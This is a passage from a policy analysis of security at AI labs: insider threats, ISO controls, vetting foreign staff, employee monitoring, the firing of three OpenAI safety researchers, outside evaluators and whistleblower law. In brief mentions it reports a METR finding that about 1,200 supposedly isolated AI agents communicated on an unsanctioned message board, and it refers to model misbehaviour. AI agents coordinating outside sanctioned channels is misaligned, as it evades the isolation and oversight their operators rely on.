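The structure would suit insider threats fairly well. An independent auditor could ask how many people can open a secret project's files and report the answer to directors, who would then not have to rely on the security team's assessment of its own work. But the signatories have not promised to use it that way, and the accord has no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

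### Whether any of this covers a conversation

None of these AI-specific rules clearly requires a company to protect what its executives say in a meeting. The closest fit is ISO 27001, the general information security standard that OpenAI cites in its framework. The standard includes controls for securing offices and rooms. Its companion guidance, ISO 27002, advises companies to use measures such as closed doors or soundproofing for confidential conversations, and to keep unauthorised recording equipment out of secure areas.

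Even so, the standard offers limited reassurance about the executives' room. A company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so an ISO certificate could cover the computers that run ChatGPT but not the boardroom. OpenAI's framework doesn't make clear which offices are included. A company can also exclude a control if it explains why, and the companion guidance is optional. Auditors check only samples, and someone could plant a microphone in a room after it passes inspection.

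Other laws do cover conversations, but they apply to the eavesdropper. The Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Alfozan, punishes the person who hides a microphone but places no duty on the company being recorded. Trade secret law comes closer to imposing one, since a company that takes no reasonable steps to protect its plans may be unable to sue when someone steals them, though it would not be fined.

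Lawmakers had good reasons to concentrate on weights. Someone who steals them can run a dangerous model without its safeguards, and SB 53 and the European code are meant to prevent very large harms. OpenAI's framework, which follows those laws, gives as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Most boardroom conversations, if leaked, could not cause harm on that scale. A company also has a strong commercial interest in keeping its plans from rivals, so it is not obvious that it needs a regulator to make it protect them.

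The argument is weaker for algorithmic secrets. A hostile government that learned how to train a better model could build a dangerous one without the original weights. The company that lost the secret would suffer only part of the harm, so it might spend less on protecting the secret than the public would want. This gap in incentives is the most important one the case exposes, and it exists whether or not the recorder captured anything.

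Lawmakers could narrow the gap in protection for research secrets by requiring companies to include them in the security goals they already have to set, and to state which insiders they expect to stop. Companies would still choose the measures, so the law wouldn't need rules about televisions and conference rooms. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for model weights, because a regulator can't ask for a list of everyone who remembers a conversation the way it can ask for a list of every copy of a model.

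### Official responses since the arrest

No bill, congressional hearing or agency guidance appears to have cited the OpenAI recording case between 13 October and early December. The main official response remains the prosecution and the statements that accompanied it. CISA revised its voluntary guide to insider threats in September, before staff found the recorder.

In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October that 20 House Democrats had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on new models until there was independent oversight. The "incidents" in the headline could include the recorder, but the requests concerned the dismissed safety researchers and the models. Protecting people who disclose information is also a very different aim from limiting what they can see.

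OpenAI itself has asked for more regulation. On 21 October, eight days after the Justice Department announced the charge, the company published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals on cybersecurity. It wants governments to require AI developers to "secure the systems they control", and lists weak access controls among the problems that have persisted for decades. It cites the Hugging Face break-in and other misbehaviour by its models as reasons to raise standards. A law based on that wording could well cover the shared code repository that worried OpenAI's former employees, but it would cover a conference room only if legislators considered a room to be a system.

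## What tighter controls cost staff, research and outside scrutiny

Limits on access mostly affect people who would never have misused it. A lock on an executives' meeting room barely inconveniences them, but splitting a laboratory into compartments, investigating its staff or reading their messages is a far greater burden, and the public bears some of it.

### Research speed

Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries, according to AsiaOne. That priority is defensible because a company that falls behind may lose customers and researchers, and its secrets will be worth less to a thief.

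It is much less clear how much compartments slow research. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that information tenting frustrated some OpenAI teams and slowed collaboration, but it gives no figures. The likely cause is duplicated work. If one team learns that a training method fails and can't tell anyone, another team may spend a month finding out the same thing.

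The US atomic bomb project is an example of the tradeoff between secrecy and speed, though it doesn't measure how much secrecy slows research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, held a regular colloquium where its scientists could discuss one another's problems, because he thought the work would go faster. The laboratory tested a bomb in little more than two years, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the design to the Soviet Union.

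The reply to DePue's argument is that theft also shrinks a company's lead. As an invented example, suppose tighter controls slow research by 5%, or about 18 days a year, and a successful theft would save a rival six months. The controls would save as much time as they lost if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by ten percentage points. If the chance was only 2% to begin with, they would lose more time than they saved. The comparison leaves out that a delay helps every rival rather than only a thief.

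It also leaves out the harm to the public if the thief is a hostile government. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to the companies.

AI companies have recently shown that they can give up some speed. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They did so amid alarm about what the models might do, not about spies, and slowing down alongside a competitor is easier than slowing down alone.

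### Foreign-born staff

Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in the Washington Post that Alfozan's arrest set off a fierce debate about the risks of Silicon Valley's international workforce (*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). Six months before the arrest, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called for a faster path to citizenship for foreign hires.

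American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites that estimate, also reports that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The 70% includes Americans who studied abroad, and the AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff. But even if the share at OpenAI were half as large, a company that excluded foreigners would lose many of its researchers.

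In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which Khawam and Schnabel published the following month, proposes a narrower approach. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls. They want AI companies to adopt technology control plans, the documents that defence contractors already use to set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The depth of each check would depend on the harm a person's access could do:

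- Most employees would go through only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- Those who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. It would cover regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
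- The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something closer to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, repeated checks and attention to financial problems.

The proposal avoids exclusion by nationality because contacts and conduct decide most cases. It borrows this approach from US arms export rules, under one of which nationality alone does not bar a person from access. But the second check could still become a nationality test in practice. An engineer from Shanghai who flies home every year to see her parents has both regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A nervous reviewer might not clear her where a sensible one would, so the system's fairness depends on who reviews her case and whether she can appeal.

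The scheme might also have missed Alfozan. As a product engineer, he could well have been in the lightest category. He also had a green card, and US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a plan covering only foreign persons would have treated him like a citizen. A deeper review could have turned up his partnership in a Saudi venture capital firm, which he did not hide, but many honest engineers have similar ties.

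In January, eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the government's laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*. They argued that China's security laws oblige its citizens to help its intelligence services, so vetting can't be enough. They have a point about vetting, which can't predict who will come under pressure later. But a ban is crude, since it would not have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, an American.

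### Discrimination law and export rules

A private company could not lawfully copy such a ban on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It makes an exception for jobs that carry a national security requirement under a statute or presidential order, but a company's own worries about espionage don't qualify. Immigration law also generally forbids employers to reject or dismiss citizens, refugees and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

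Export rules, however, require companies to consider nationality. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the government treats that as an export to the person's home country. The company may need a licence. If it does, the employee can't do the controlled work until the licence is granted. Just Security notes that nationals of some partner countries qualify for exceptions. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with them.

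An employer can therefore break the law by asking too little or too much. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking its compliance with export rules. It is safer to identify the controlled work first, then check only the people who need to do it.

California law adds a further difficulty. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want a suspected agent to read the assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation.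 That would protect the government's sources, but an innocent engineer could lose her project for reasons that neither she nor her manager is allowed to see. Congress should include an independent appeal in any such system.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risk of building investigations around a country. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university. He lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in 2021. The department dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after arresting him.

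The damage went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will go. But losing even a few of its best researchers would harm an AI company more than many thefts would.

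The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant because of past affiliations, the scientist still has the idea, and a foreign funder may pay for it. The same could happen with an engineer whom a nervous employer pushes out.

Organisations that must vet large numbers of people may also be tempted to automate the work. After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon planned to use AI to check the China ties of professors it funds. Experts warned that the software may misunderstand research partnerships and so hide real espionage unless a person makes the final judgement (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

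### Monitoring and trust

Monitoring employees doesn't restrict their access, but it does reduce their privacy. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI companies log what employees type into internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains. Prosecutors' account of Alfozan's alleged questions shows how useful such a log can be. But the log would also record any questions other employees asked about parental leave, visa problems or how to complain about a manager.

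An employee deciding whether to report a safety problem might well ask the company's own assistant about the company's policy. If security staff can read the question, they may learn of the complaint before the employee makes it. Employees who realise this will stop asking, and some will probably drop the complaint.

The checks can also extend to personal devices. OpenAI reportedly examined the personal phones of the three safety researchers it later dismissed, according to Constantin, and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A leaker would have good reason to use that setting, but so would anyone who wanted a private conversation. A company investigating an incident has a legitimate interest in keeping records of what its staff told outsiders, but it could do this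 better by requiring them to use a company account for such conversations.

Employees at AI companies handle unusually valuable information, and bank traders already accept recorded phone lines. These are persuasive reasons to monitor systems that hold model weights despite the privacy objection, but much less persuasive reasons to monitor private phones. California's privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023, and generally requires large employers to tell staff what they collect and why. A company could go further by sealing the logs and requiring two people outside an employee's management chain to approve any search for that employee's name. This would matter most to innocent employees, since even a good monitoring system may flag dozens of them for each real insider threat.

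Security teams benefit from being careful with tighter controls because they rely on tips, and people are less likely to bring a worry about a colleague to a department they fear.

### The dismissed safety researchers

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is the best recent example of how secrecy rules can affect people who work on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, the day after OpenAI's staff found the recorder, though nobody has connected the two. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the Journal's report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

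OpenAI said the alleged breaches of its information rules formed a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not publish the details.

In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed.

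OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. If her account is accurate, stricter access control, such as permission that expired automatically, would have protected her by preventing her from opening the message.

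OpenAI may be keeping evidence private for legal reasons or out of consideration for the three. Their letter is naturally the most favourable version of what they did. Korbak says he got his reason orally, which makes it hard to check. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October asked 11 sets of questions about the firings and related incidents.

Secrecy rules can affect honest safety researchers even if a company doesn't want to silence them. A finding that an unreleased model is dangerous is usually confidential. To get an outside expert's opinion, the researcher has to describe at least part of the finding, and confidentiality rules apply whatever the reason for sharing it. If the rules are vague, many people will break them in their ordinary work, and the company can then choose whom to punish. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2024. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*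 reports that he said OpenAI had objected to outside conversations that were normal at the company, and that several dozen former colleagues agreed they were normal.

Restricting information to the people on a project also means that a researcher outside it may never learn of the danger. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask it to abandon secrecy. Clear rules would help the security team as much as the researchers, because a rule is easier to enforce when everyone knows what it forbids.

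### Access for outside evaluators

That same autumn, AI companies were giving some outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

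A company can therefore cut the number of engineers who can open a secret project and still admit people whose job is to check it. Adding a few evaluators increases the risk only slightly. If each person has a 0.05% chance of misusing access in a given year, the invented figure used earlier, adding six evaluators to a group of 100 would raise the chance that at least one person does so from about 4.9% to 5.2%. The evaluators would be insiders too, so they would need the same vetting and logging as staff.

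The public has already benefited from this kind of access. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. But evaluators work within a scope the company has agreed to. They may not know which file to ask for, and often depend on an employee like Korbak to tell them. If employees fear they could be fired for talking to evaluators, the evaluators will learn less, however many files they can open.

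### Protection for whistleblowers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects US whistleblowers from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. But many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal, so the Act may not protect people who disclose trade secrets to report them.

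California's SB 53 goes further by protecting some warnings about catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who discovered such a risk could be left unprotected. Compartmentalizing information also makes it more likely that only a few people know about a danger.

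Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours this standard over California's because an employee would not have to show that a catastrophe was possible. The proposal would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In a case like that of the three researchers, OpenAI might then have to give its reasons at a public hearing.

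Protection for employees who report concerns is compatible with tight access control. An employee could be allowed to report to a regulator without being allowed to send the same file to a journalist or a competitor, and a spy would have no use for the channel. A company could help by naming people outside the project who are allowed to hear any concern, and by having someone other than the security team review the dismissal of an employee who has raised one.

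An employee who takes a concern to an independent evaluator such as METR is a harder case, because SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list, but they would have to decide which organisations qualify and what security to require, since a small nonprofit holding several AI companies' secrets would itself be an attractive target.
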